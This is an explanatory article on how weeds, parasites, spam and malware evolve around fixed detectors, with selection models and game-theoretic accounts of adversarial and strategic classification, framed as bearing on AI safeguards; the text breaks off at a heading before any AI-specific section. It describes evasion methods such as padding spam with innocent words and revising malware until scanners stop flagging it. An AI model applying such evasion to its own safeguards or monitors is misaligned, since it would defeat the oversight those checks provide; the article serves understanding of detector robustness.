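# How Populations Evolve Around Fixed Classifiers, and What It Implies for AI Safeguards

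## What it means for a population to evolve around a detector

Some farm sprayers now carry cameras. Software classifies each plant as the boom passes over it and opens a nozzle only above the weeds. Suppose a few ryegrass seedlings in a wheat field look slightly more like wheat than the rest, and the software classifies them as wheat. They get no herbicide and set seed, so a large share of next year's ryegrass descends from them. If the farmer runs the same software year after year, the ryegrass in that field should look more and more like wheat, even though nobody is trying to breed it that way.

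The ryegrass would then have evolved around a detector. When a detector removes the cases it recognises, the cases it misses remain. If those reproduce, or if people copy them, the population shifts towards forms the detector cannot recognise. Biologists have studied this in weeds and malaria parasites. Engineers see something similar in spam, fraud and malware, and companies that build AI models now have to ask whether their models' safeguards face the same problem.

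The evolution of weeds to evade cameras in wheat fields is still mostly a forecast. John Deere, Carbon Robotics and other firms are building camera-guided weeders, but Vision Systems Design's *Precision Agriculture* describes adoption as limited. Guy Coleman, a weed researcher at the University of Copenhagen, sees no reason why weeds wouldn't adapt to cameras too. He points out in GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection* that hand weeding in rice fields drove barnyardgrass to look like rice, and that cameras will cover far more ground, more often.

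### Detectors and their errors

A detector is any rule, test, person or model that sorts cases into those to act against and those to leave alone. A farm worker weeding with a hoe is a detector, and so is a blood test. The line between the two groups is called the decision boundary. If a sprayer's software scores each plant on how much it looks like wheat and sprays only those below a certain threshold, that threshold is the decision boundary.

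Detectors make two kinds of mistake. In the spam filter example from Google's machine learning course, a false positive is a legitimate email sent to the spam folder, and a false negative is spam that reaches the inbox. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini-3 model reports on how 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs behaved when run. Gemini flagged 481 of the malicious programs, passed 16 as harmless and returned an error on the other three. It also flagged 44 of the harmless programs. *Trident* describes that false positive rate as too high for practical use, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones in the real world.

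Moving the boundary usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In an interview with GROW, Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, asked whether the machine should spray a plant it can't clearly identify, and sometimes kill the crop, or hold off, and sometimes leave a weed. He leaves that choice to the programmers and the farmers.

The two errors affect evolution very differently. Wrongly flagging the 44 harmless programs inconveniences their owners. The 16 malicious programs are evaders, members of the target population that the detector misses, and they remain in circulation for the next round. A boundary drawn generously to protect the crop or legitimate email therefore also leaves more room for evaders.

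A fixed, or frozen, detector keeps the same decision rule while the population changes. An adaptive detector is one that someone retrains, replaces or re-tunes in response to the inputs it has received.

### What evolution requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. While all three hold, the population will change. The conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin remarked that cultural inheritance would do as well as genes.

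The individuals need not be alive. Lewontin described experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules multiplied in a simple mixture of ingredients and a copying enzyme. One mutant RNA resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. Without the chemical, the mutant and the ordinary form both doubled every minute. With it, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary form every 4.1, so the mutant multiplied about seventeenfold in the time the ordinary form took to quadruple.

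The gap between 2.0 and 4.1 is a selection pressure, which is the difference in survival or reproduction that some agent creates between those that escape it and the rest. Here the agent is a chemical, and in other cases it is a detector. The mutant's resistance did not hold it back once the chemical was gone, but evaders often do lose something by evading. A spammer who garbles every word to get past a filter will probably sell fewer pills. The cost of evasion is whatever an evader loses in growth, reach or function by carrying the trait that hides it.

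The same conditions look like this in four populations that face detectors:

| Population | What varies | How it passes on | What the detector removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weed in a crop | Leaf shape, colour, upright growth | Seed | Plants that look unlike the crop |
| Malaria parasite | Whether it makes the protein that a test detects | Genes | Infections that the test reveals and a clinic then treats |
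| Spam campaign | Wording, links, sender addresses | Spammers reuse the templates that reached inboxes | Messages that go to the spam folder |
| Malware family | File contents, disguise, behaviour | Authors reuse code and copy techniques | Files that security software blocks |

Inheritance here means that people copy and reuse what worked, since spam does not reproduce on its own. There is decent evidence of this in malware. Saul and colleagues found that new malicious programs often share behaviours with older ones, enough for rules written from the old samples to catch many of the new ones.

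But human adversaries, unlike weeds, can also test their work against a detector and revise it before release. Saul and colleagues cite earlier research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of a program to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results, and revise until nothing flags the file. Their changes are aimed at evading detection, and the failed versions are discarded before release. A population of malware can therefore come to evade a detector that has removed hardly any of it from circulation.

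### Model, mimic and operator

The idea that weeding shapes weeds is older than this software. Nikolai Vavilov, a Russian plant scientist who died in 1943, argued that rye began as a weed of wheat and barley. Early farmers had trouble telling it from their crop. Where winters were colder and soils poorer, rye outgrew the wheat and eventually became the crop.

Biologists call this crop mimicry, or Vavilovian mimicry. In *Vavilovian Mimicry* (2014), the weed scientist J. Scott McElroy describes three roles. The model is the crop, the mimic is the weed that comes to resemble it, and the operator is the human, animal or machine that tells the two apart. McElroy's "operator" corresponds to the more general term "detector".

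When a machine sorts the seeds, a weed only has to resemble the crop in the property the machine sorts by. Common vetch normally has rounded seeds, but a form with flat seeds contaminated lentils, and nobody could separate the two kinds of seed. When a researcher crossed flat-seeded vetch with the ordinary kind, the second generation had three round-seeded plants for every flat-seeded one, the classic ratio when a single gene controls a trait. The flat-seeded form was still vetch in every other way.

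McElroy also proposes counting herbicide resistance as mimicry, with the herbicide as operator. A selective herbicide sorts plants by killing the weed and leaving the crop, and on this view a resistant weed has come to match the crop biochemically instead of visually.

The comparison holds up surprisingly well in wheat. *Functional Characterization of Cytochromes P450 Linked to Herbicide Detoxification and Selectivity* (Goldberg-Cavalleri, Franco-Ortega and colleagues, 2025) explains that wheat survives the herbicides farmers use against wild grasses mainly because it breaks them down faster than the grasses do. Resistant blackgrass, the worst weed of British wheat, has also evolved faster breakdown. The details match only loosely. Three related enzymes have major roles in wheat when farmers add a "safener", a chemical that speeds up the crop's own detoxification. In resistant blackgrass,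 a single enzyme from the same family does most of the detoxification, and the safener does not boost it.

Still, the spray lands on resistant blackgrass as it does on every other plant, and the blackgrass survives. If a camera misses ryegrass because it looks like wheat, a better camera might correct the mistake, but better recognition wouldn't help with resistant blackgrass because the farmer can already see exactly where it is.

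Some resistance has no counterpart in the crop. Khatri (2026), in *The P450 EcCYP89B16 broadens the metabolic landscape of herbicide resistance in barnyardgrass*, distinguishes two routes: either less active herbicide reaches its target inside the plant, or the target changes so that the herbicide no longer works properly on it. As far as the account by Goldberg-Cavalleri and colleagues goes, conventional wheat does not rely on a different target, so a weed that survives wheat herbicides through a changed target is not imitating the wheat.

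McElroy himself saw difficulties with his proposal. Farmers sometimes spray horseweed before they plant anything, so there is no crop in the field for it to resemble. He kept the proposal anyway, but offered an alternative definition covering any "natural selection associated with agricultural practices". He conceded that this would include seemingly every way that weeds adapt to farming. That is too broad to be much use for thinking about detectors, because hiding from recognition and surviving the treatment call for different remedies.

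### Three ways past a detector

A population can evade a detector by losing the marker it looks for. The most common rapid tests for malaria detect a protein called HRP2, and some parasites have lost the gene for it, so they did not need to acquire anything new. WHO's *Response plan to pfhrp2 gene deletions, second edition* cites reports of such deletions from over 40 countries. A defender can respond by testing for another marker, if one exists and somebody makes the test.

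Resembling the harmless class requires more of the evader, because it has to take on the features of something else, such as the leaves of wheat or the flat seed of a lentil. The distinction nearly disappears for a test that checks one protein, since a healthy person's blood also lacks that protein. The obvious response to this mimicry is to measure more features. Law suggests infrared or multispectral sensors, which might separate plants that look alike in ordinary light.

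The remaining way to evolve around a detector is to survive the action it triggers. The Weed Science Society of America's official *herbicide resistance and herbicide tolerance definitions* describe resistance as an inherited ability to survive and reproduce after a dose that would normally kill the wild type. Even if recognition worked perfectly, the treatment has to change.

Confusing these can easily waste effort. Coleman gives the example of a farmer who adds precision tillage to spraying but lets one algorithm guide both. A weed that the algorithm mistakes for wheat escapes both the blade and the spray, so adding tillage gives the farmer no extra protection against mimicry. A species can also evolve more than one way to escape control. Barnyardgrass, for example, has produced both rice look-alikes and herbicide-resistant populations.

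### Change that the detector did not cause

A detector can get worse without anything evolving around it. Machine-learning researchers call any change over time in the data a model receives "concept drift" (in evolutionary biology, "drift" means change by chance). Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish exogenous changes, which come from outside, from endogenous ones, which the deployed model causes. In their hospital examples, an ageing population changes who the patients are regardless of the hospital's software, whereas a triage model may alter when and how patients arrive.

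A falling catch rate does not show which of these is happening. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) warns that two drifts that look statistically similar may need quite different responses. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues list malware, fraud and spam as areas where detectors cause drift, and note that standard drift-detection tools cannot distinguish this kind from others.

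Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether a model's verdicts are changing the cases it receives. For some of the incoming cases, the operator stops using the model and assigns verdicts by an arbitrary checkerboard pattern, then swaps the pattern at regular intervals. If the cases become more or less frequent in step with the verdicts, the verdicts are the cause. The method did well in simulations, though it raised a false alarm in up to a fifth of the runs that contained no such effect. It has been tested only on artificial data and on real datasets into which the researchers had inserted the effect themselves. Trying it on a live malware filter would mean letting through files that the filter would have blocked, and few security teams are likely to agree to that.

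Biologists face a version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that knowing one variant out-reproduces another doesn't establish that a given trait is the reason. Upright ryegrass might spread because the camera misses it or because it catches more light among the wheat.

In the malware literature, a "static" detector examines a file without running it, while a "dynamic" one runs the file in a sealed environment and watches what it does. A static detector can still be updated, so it isn't necessarily fixed. Saul and colleagues compared two versions of a static classifier, a fixed one trained once on malware from September 2019 and earlier, and one that received monthly updates. Over the following year, the fixed version caught 93.6% of malicious files and the updated version caught 95.8%.

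The files date from 2019 and 2020, years before Saul and colleagues ran their experiment on them, so the gap can't come from malware evolving around their frozen classifier. Malware authors may have been responding to similar products then on the market, or malware may have changed for other reasons.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can be used to work out what follows from stated assumptions, including how fast, but not to show that the assumptions are true. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (2025) notes that parasites lacking the HRP2 gene have been found in 40 of 47 surveyed countries. Any projection of where they will spread next depends on quantities that are hard to measure, such as how much losing the gene reduces the parasite's fitness.

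Controlled experiments are much better at establishing cause, because the experimenter chooses which individuals breed. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, Coleman selected ryegrass for its resemblance to wheat. Within two generations, the plants' form shifted towards that of wheat, with a heritability of 0.43, which means roughly that inherited differences accounted for 43% of the variation. Ryegrass therefore has the heritable variation that mimicry needs to evolve. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen on a farm, where seed arrives from neighbouring fields and other pressures act on the plants.

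Field researchers study real populations, but usually only after those populations have changed. VanWallendael (2026) writes in *What we learn from weed genetics* that researchers almost never see a weed population before it evolves the trait that interests them. His project, PopuWeed, is trying to fix this by collecting leaves from the same places every year, and so far it has frozen samples from around 20 populations, collected in 2024 and 2025.

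Records of deployed systems offer the scale and real adversaries that experiments lack. But a detector doesn't log what it misses, so evaders enter the record only when something else finds them, such as a second blood test or a customer who reports a theft. If a spam filter blocks fewer messages every month, it may be receiving less spam or missing more of it.

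## How fast evasion spreads past a fixed detector, in theory

Coleman's ryegrass shifted towards wheat within two generations, but he picked the parents himself. In a sprayed field, where nobody picks the parents, how fast evaders spread depends on how much the detector removes, how much evasion reduces fitness, and how many evaders there were to start with.

### The odds model

Imagine a population with two forms, one that the detector can recognise and one that it always misses. Each generation, the detector removes a share d of the detectable form before it reproduces. It removes no evaders, but evasion costs each of them a share c of its offspring. So 1,000 detectable individuals leave as many offspring as 1,000 × (1−d) undisturbed ones would, and 1,000 evaders leave as many as 1,000 × (1−c). The ratio of evaders to detectable forms, known as the odds, therefore changes every generation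 by a factor of

(1−c) / (1−d)

Anything that hits both forms equally, such as a drought, cancels out.

If d is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If evaders start at one in a million, their odds after n generations are 9ⁿ in a million. They make up half the population once 9ⁿ reaches a million, which takes 6.3 generations. The other rows below use the same method, with c = 0.1.

| Situation | Factor per generation | Change in evaders' share | Generations |
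|---|---|---|---|
| Detector removes 90% of detectable forms | 9 | One in a million to half | About 6 |
| Detector removes 50% | 1.8 | One in a million to half | About 24 |
| Detector removes 90%, but reaches only half the population | 1.64 | One in a million to half | About 28 |
| Detector withdrawn | 0.9 | Half to 1% | About 44 |

In the third row, half the population lives in a refuge, where the detector does not act. Detectable forms have a survival rate of 100% inside the refuge and 10% outside it, which averages 55%, so the ratio is 0.9/0.55, or 1.64. The refuge more than quadruples the time evasion takes to spread, but only because 55% of the detectable weeds now survive instead of 10%, a tradeoff a farmer might not find worthwhile.

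The time evaders take to spread depends only weakly on their starting frequency. If they start at one in a billion instead of one in a million, they need about three more generations at d = 0.9 and nearly twelve more at d = 0.5.

These numbers are plausible for real pests. Georghiou and Taylor (1986), in *Factors Influencing the Evolution of Resistance*, list how long soil insects took to evolve resistance to the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin. Root maggots, which have three or four generations a year, took five years, while a sugarcane wireworm with a two-year life cycle took twenty. Every species on the list took between 8 and 20 generations.

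The list covers only a handful of species, though. In *Influence of generation time on the rate of response to selection*, Rosenheim and Tabashnik gathered data on 682 North American pests and found no linear relationship between generations per year and the evolution of resistance. Resistance evolved fastest in species with intermediate generation times, and the pattern varied a great deal. So the model gives a time in generations, but multiplying by the length of a life cycle is a risky way to convert it into years.

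### When evasion does not spread

Evaders become more common only if the factor is above 1. If the detector reaches a share e of the population, this requires e × d to be larger than c. With d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a detector that reaches less than a ninth of the population doesn't favour evaders. Evasion also doesn't spread if it reduces the evader's success more than the detector would. A spammer who loses 95% of his sales by garbling his messages would sell more by writing plainly and losing 90% to the filter.

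It is hard to know in advance how much evasion will reduce fitness, and sometimes the reduction is tiny. *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* (2023), a modelling paper on Johnsongrass, notes that resistance through a changed herbicide target does not necessarily reduce a plant's fitness considerably.

Once someone switches the detector off, only the evaders' fitness disadvantage works against them. The ratio of evaders to non-evaders, which grew ninefold per generation while the detector was on, now shrinks by a tenth per generation. Evaders take about 44 generations to fall from half the population to 1%, and about 131 to fall to one in a million. If a farmer switched the same detector back on after 44 generations, evaders would again make up half the population in about two more.

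*Population Biology of Pesticide Resistance* (1986) also concludes that recovery from pesticide resistance will take substantially longer than the resistance took to arise, and may in practice never finish. In the field evidence it reviews, resistance genes became rarer fairly quickly in some populations after farmers stopped using a pesticide, but hardly changed in frequency in others.

One reason is that evolution can reduce c itself, because other genes that soften the side effects of resistance spread along with it. Georghiou and Taylor describe a laboratory experiment in which Abedi and Brown repeatedly selected for resistance and then relaxed the selection. After several cycles, resistance evolved much faster than at first and was more stable. Georghiou and Taylor say this was almost certainly due to such modifier genes.

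### Where the first evader comes from

In the cases so far, evaders were present from the start. If there are none, evasion can't spread until a mutation produces one. The average number of new mutants per generation is the population size times the mutation rate. If one seed in 100 million carries the right mutation, a field that produces a million seeds a year would take about a century to produce its first evader, while a region that produces ten billion would produce about a hundred every year.

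Jasieniuk, Brûlé-Babel and Morrison (1996) therefore conclude, in *The evolution and genetics of herbicide resistance in weeds*, that heavy infestations can make resistance likely even when mutation is very rare. But some populations seem unable to produce the mutation at all. Georghiou and Taylor cite the corn borer, which showed no sign of resistance after many years of intensive DDT treatment in the US corn belt, while house flies in many areas became resistant within two or three years.

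A single evader's line can also die out by chance. If evaders leave two surviving offspring on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, about one new line in five still dies out. If they leave 1.1 on average, more than four in five do. The odds model ignores this because it treats a population as a set of smoothly changing proportions, which is a good approximation for thousands of evaders but not for one.

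A strong detector can eradicate a small population before any evader appears. If each surviving weed leaves five offspring and a detector removes 90% of the weeds in each generation, every generation is half the size of the last. A population that starts at 10,000 will then produce about 20,000 plants in total before it dies out. If one plant in a million is an evader, the chance that any of them evades is about 2%. With 10 million weeds at the start, the expected number of evaders is about 20. A detector that removes only half the weeds would never eradicate either population, because the population would grow 2.5-fold each generation.

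So a high d speeds up the spread of evaders that already exist and, in a small population, may prevent them from ever existing.

### Refuges and mating

The refuge in the table only dilutes the detector's effect. In species that mate, a refuge can slow the spread of evasion much more, because most plants and animals carry two copies of each gene.

A gene can have a resistant version, R, and a susceptible version, S, so an insect may carry RR, RS or SS. Georghiou and Taylor show that whether RS insects survive depends on the dose. In their data on mosquito larvae, RS larvae survived a small dose of permethrin but died at a larger one. A high enough dose therefore makes resistance recessive in practice, meaning that only RR insects survive.

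While R is rare, hardly any insects are RR. If one gene copy in a thousand is R, only about one insect in a million is RR. Suppose the spray kills 90% of the SS and RS insects and none of the RR insects, whose fitness is reduced by the usual 10%. R copies then become only about 0.8% more common each generation, compared with a ninefold increase in the odds model, because nearly all of them are in RS insects, which the spray kills at the same rate as SS insects.

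If susceptible insects fly in from an untreated refuge after spraying and make up 1% of the insects that breed, they dilute R slightly faster than the spray concentrates it, so resistance declines. But if R starts at two copies in a thousand, it rises despite the same spray and immigration. The tipping point is about 1.3 in a thousand. Georghiou and Taylor call it an unstable equilibrium, and much of their advice amounts to staying below it by using a high dose, keeping susceptible insects arriving, and starting before R is common.

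They cite some suggestive cases. The most resistant house flies in California lived in poultry houses whose screens, meant to keep flies out, also excluded susceptible mates. A mite that lives inside citrus buds, sheltered from the spray, had not developed resistance after several years of treatment, but a related mite that feeds on the leaf surface had. In each case, the pests being compared also differ in many other ways, so the comparisons can't establish that refuges caused the difference in resistance.

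Spam templates and malware files don't mate, so a refuge for them would only dilute selection pressure, as in the odds model. There would be no tipping point to stay below.

### Gressel and Segel's seed bank

Weeds have a refuge underground. In 1978 the plant scientist Jonathan Gressel and the mathematician Lee Segel published *The paucity of plants evolving genetic resistance to herbicides*, which asked why so few weeds had become resistant. Bagavathiannan and Norsworthy (2016), in *Modeling the evolution of herbicide resistance in weeds*, describe it as pioneering. Gressel and Segel modelled a field that gets the same herbicide every year. The share of resistant plants after n years is

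N₀ × (1 + fα/b)ⁿ

where N₀ is the starting share, α is the survival rate of resistant plants divided by that of susceptible ones, f is the fitness of resistant plants relative to susceptible ones without herbicide, and b is the average number of years a seed lasts in the soil.

A herbicide that kills 90% of susceptible plants and no resistant ones gives α = 10. If resistance lowers fitness by 10%, f is 0.9 and fα is 9, as in the odds model. If seeds last one year, the resistant share grows tenfold a year and rises from one in a million to 1% in four years. If seeds last five years, the share grows 2.8-fold a year and the same rise takes about nine years. Growth is slower because most seedlings each spring come from seed shed before the latest rounds of spraying, which keeps susceptible plants in the field. The formula works only while resistance is rare, since it would eventually give a share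 above 100%.

The seed bank also slows the decline of resistance. Once it has filled with seeds from resistant plants, those seeds keep sprouting for years after the farmer changes herbicide.

Gressel and Segel's explanation for the scarcity of resistance was reasonable, but models of this kind are hard to check. Bagavathiannan and Norsworthy point out that researchers still lack good figures for mutation rates, starting frequencies and fitness costs. The models are more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting the year a herbicide will fail.

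### When many genes shape the trait

No single gene makes ryegrass look like wheat. Leaf width, colour and posture all vary by degrees, and many genes affect each of them. For traits like this, breeders use a different equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the average trait value of the individuals that survive to breed and that of the whole population. The response is how far the next generation's average moves. Suppose ryegrass plants average 40 on a 100-point scale of resemblance to wheat, and those the camera misses average 50, a differential of 10. With the heritability of 0.43 that Coleman measured, the next generation's average should rise by 0.43 × 10 = 4.3 points, to 44.3.

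Via (1986), in *Quantitative Genetic Models and the Evolution of Pesticide Resistance*, applies the equation to pesticides, with tolerance to the chemical in place of resemblance. The heritability term includes only "additive" genetic variation, the part that parents reliably pass on. Via expects the equation to hold for several generations, after which heritability must be measured again because selection uses up variation.

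A defender sees very different warning signs under the two kinds of inheritance. The table below tracks a fixed detector that initially catches 90% of a population. In the middle column, a single gene confers complete evasion but reduces fitness by 10%, and it starts at a frequency of one in a million. In the right-hand column, resemblance follows a bell curve, has a heritability of 0.43 and does not reduce fitness, and the detector catches every plant below a fixed score.

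| Generation | Caught, one gene | Caught, many genes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 51% |
| 3 | 90% | 37% |
| 4 | 89% | 28% |
| 5 | 85% | 22% |
| 6 | 59% | 17% |
| 7 | 16% | 14% |
| 8 | 2% | 12% |

When evasion depends on many genes, the detector starts failing immediately, but its decline slows because it exerts less selection pressure as it catches fewer plants. When evasion depends on one gene, the detector seems to work perfectly for four generations, then becomes nearly useless over the next four. The many-gene column is probably too pessimistic because it assumes the bell curve's spread never shrinks, and selection this harsh would shrink it.

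Whether evasion comes from one large change or many small ones depends partly on the detector. Via suggests that single-gene resistance is common in the field because farmers spray so heavily. A slightly more tolerant plant gains little if the dose kills it anyway, but lower doses allow small improvements to add up. Bagavathiannan and Norsworthy report that low doses of herbicide selected for resistance involving many genes in annual ryegrass.

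### Why vaccines outlast drugs

Drugs and vaccines offer a natural comparison because both put germs under heavy pressure to evolve, but germs have evolved resistance to drugs much more readily. Within six years of penicillin's introduction, most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals resisted it. Most human vaccines still protect people decades after their introduction. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) argue that this difference arises mostly because vaccines act early and on many targets.

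Doctors usually give a drug once a patient is ill. By then a few germs have multiplied into a huge, varied population that can already spread to other people. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks the germs while there are still few of them. In one study of rodents, tuberculosis vaccination cut the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Fewer germs produce proportionally fewer mutants. Early action also makes partial resistance less useful. A germ that survives a drug slightly longer has more time to infect someone else, but surviving slightly longer doesn't help it spread if the immune system clears the infection before it becomes contagious.

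The HIV drug zidovudine shows how much timing matters. The virus routinely evolved resistance when doctors gave the drug alone to patients who already had HIV, but the same drug cut healthcare workers' risk of infection fivefold when they took it just after exposure.

Many drugs block one step in one chemical pathway, so one mutation may be enough to escape. If a germ has to escape two independent attacks at once, and each escape requires a one-in-a-million mutation, only one germ in a trillion will have both. Vaccines lead the body to mount many more than two attacks. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person may carry about 100 distinct antibodies against the toxin, and different people carry different sets, so a mutant that escapes one person's antibodies may fail in the next person.

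Laboratory experiments provide the best support for this half of the argument. Measles virus and poliovirus readily mutate to escape a single type of antibody in a dish, but neither has escaped its vaccine. This suggests that the number of simultaneous immune attacks holds them back.

Kennedy and Read concede that some vaccines have failed to hold, and they argue that each of these lacked at least one of the two features:

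| Pathogen | How it evolved | What the vaccine lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Marek's disease virus, in chickens | Undermined two generations of vaccines | Early action: vaccinated birds stayed healthy but still carried and spread the virus |
| *Yersinia ruckeri*, in farmed fish | Lost its flagella, in four separate lineages | Independent targets: one mutation defeated several immune attacks |
| Pneumococcus | Swapped genes with a type outside the vaccine | Independent targets: a new capsule escaped all the antibodies to the old one |
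| Hepatitis B virus | Single mutations in the protein the vaccine contains | Many targets: protection rests almost entirely on a stretch of nine amino acids |
| Whooping cough bacterium | Stopped making pertactin, one of the vaccine's few ingredients | Both: the newer vaccines have few targets and may not prevent infection |

The pattern is persuasive, but Kennedy and Read found it by looking back at a short list of failures, and it isn't hard to find at least one of two features missing. They also acknowledge that the comparison may be biased, because researchers may have managed to develop vaccines only against germs that were already bad at changing their surface. HIV, hepatitis C and malaria have proved very hard to vaccinate against, partly because they vary so much. Kennedy and Read reply that if this bias exists, their two features might explain it.

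Kennedy and Read also leave out serotype replacement, in which a vaccine covers some types of a germ and the uncovered types take over. They compare it to a different infection moving in after a course of antibiotics, since the vaccine still works against the types it was made for. That comparison is fair if the question is whether the vaccine has failed. But for a detector that is supposed to catch the whole population, the uncovered types are evaders, and they may be common from the first day. In the odds model, evaders that start at 10% of the population reach half in a single generation at d = 0.9 and c = 0.1. Kennedy and Read would not expect early action or multiple targets to prevent this rise.

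## What theory says happens when the detector is updated

A farmer whose sprayer starts missing ryegrass will probably ask for new software, and the ryegrass will then evolve around the new version. Biologists call it co-evolution when two populations or systems adapt to each other. The odds model treated d, the share of detectable forms that the detector removes, as a constant. Once the operator updates the detector, d depends on how the evaders last adapted, and the process may or may not stabilize.

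The best-known idea about co-evolution, the Red Queen hypothesis, came from fossils. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used data on how long 25,000 groups of organisms had lasted to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long intervals, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. An old lineage was about as likely to die out as a young one, which is odd if evolution makes species better at surviving. Van Valen proposed that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also evolving, so it has to keep adapting just to maintain its chances of survival. He named the hypothesis after the chess queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

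Palaeontologists still argue about how constant extinction rates are and how much extinction is due to climate and other physical changes. For detectors, the useful part of the idea is that a steady catch rate doesn't mean nothing is evolving. A team might improve its spam filter every month for ten years and still catch the same share of spam.

### Arms races and cycles

Two different processes can produce a steady catch rate. In an arms race, both sides keep developing new methods, and a modern evader would get past any older detector. In a cycle, old forms of evasion return once the operator stops looking for them.

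In a small game, updating the detector produces a cycle. Suppose every spam message uses disguise A or disguise B, and spammers copy whatever got through. Detector A removes 90% of the messages in disguise A and none of those in disguise B, and detector B does the opposite. The operator can run only one detector at a time, and picks the one that matches the previous round's more common disguise. At the start, 80% of messages use disguise A and the operator is running detector A.

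| Round | Disguise A | Disguise B | Detector in use | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | A | 72% |
| 2 | 29% | 71% | A | 26% |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | B | 87% |
| 4 | 29% | 71% | B | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | B | 18% |
| 6 | 98% | 2% | A | 88% |
| 7 | 80% | 20% | A | 72% |

In round 1 the ratio of disguise A to disguise B falls tenfold, from 4:1 to 0.4:1. The operator chooses the detector from the previous round's data, so detector A stays on for round 2, when most messages already use disguise B. In round 5 the same delay keeps detector B on when most messages have returned to disguise A. Round 7 is identical to round 1, so the cycle repeats.

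Over the six rounds the operator catches 59% of spam on average. That is much better than freezing detector A, which would catch 72%, then 26%, then less than 4%. An operator who could react to the current round's messages would catch 68%, so the delay lowers the average by nine percentage points.

If the operator could run both detectors at once, they would catch 90% in every round and neither disguise would gain on the other. Then a spammer would invent disguise C, which would spread as in the odds model until the operator built a third detector. Spammers would then need a disguise D. Each new detector in this arms race would add its own false positives.

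One way to tell the two apart is to try an old detector on new cases. In round 6 of the table, the detector from round 1 catches 88% of messages, whereas in an arms race it would catch hardly any. Biologists can make this comparison with bacteria and the viruses that infect them by freezing ancestors and thawing them later. An operator stuck in a cycle would benefit from keeping old detectors.

### A filter that expects to be attacked

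In the game above, the operator only reacts. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to build a spam filter that predicts the spammer's next move.

They started with an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores. In the simplest version of their game, the spammer knows all the scores, gains 20 points for each message that gets through, and loses 1 for each word added. The spammer's best plan is to add the most innocent-looking words first, and to leave the message alone if getting it through would take more than about 20 words.

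Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the simulated spammer had padded them.

For each incoming message, the new filter calculates which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it. The more likely those originals are, the more suspicious the filter considers the message. It missed 93 of the padded messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before any padding. It also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. A spammer would have disguised anything that looked like obvious spam, so a message that still looks that way is probably legitimate. The new filter did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, but the ordinary filter missed 408.

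Dalvi and colleagues then repeated the game, retraining the filter after every round. The spammer and filter never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. The spammer padded messages with the words the filter rated least spam-like, so after retraining, the filter treated those words as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, and after the next retraining the filter rated them as innocent again. This is the cycle from the table, with two sets of words in place of the two disguises.

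### Raising the threshold

Spammers and the people who run spam filters want opposite things, but many people who try to influence a classifier are entitled to pass it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

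The game has two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier, and "Contestant" then changes his features if getting accepted is worth the effort or expense. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move first and the other responds.

Suppose admission is worth 1 to a family and each extra book costs k. A family fewer than 1/k books short of the threshold will buy the difference, and a family further away won't. If k is 0.01, 1/k is 100, so a school that wants families with at least 200 books and sets the threshold at 200 will admit almost everyone who started with more than 100.

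The school's best response is to raise the threshold by 1/k, to 300. Reaching it would cost families that started with fewer than 200 books more than admission is worth, so the school admits only qualified families. But a qualified family with 250 books now has to buy another 50, which costs half of what admission is worth. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to qualified people the "social burden". If qualified families are spread evenly between 200 and 400 books, the social burden is a quarter of what admission is worth.

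This solution works only because qualified applicants can respond too. Wheat can't change its appearance when a farmer makes the software stricter. People who write ordinary email don't study spam filters, so Dalvi and colleagues assume that only the spammer adapts. When legitimate cases don't respond, a designer who raises the threshold loses those that fall between the old threshold and the new one.

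Hardt and colleagues show that the same approach works with many features as long as costs are "separable". Roughly, each profile is assigned a number, and the cost of moving to a profile with a higher number is the difference between the two. Jury only has to choose a threshold on this number, and an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal one from examples. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve. No polynomial-time method can always find one unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, and theorists believe they are not.

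### When retraining settles

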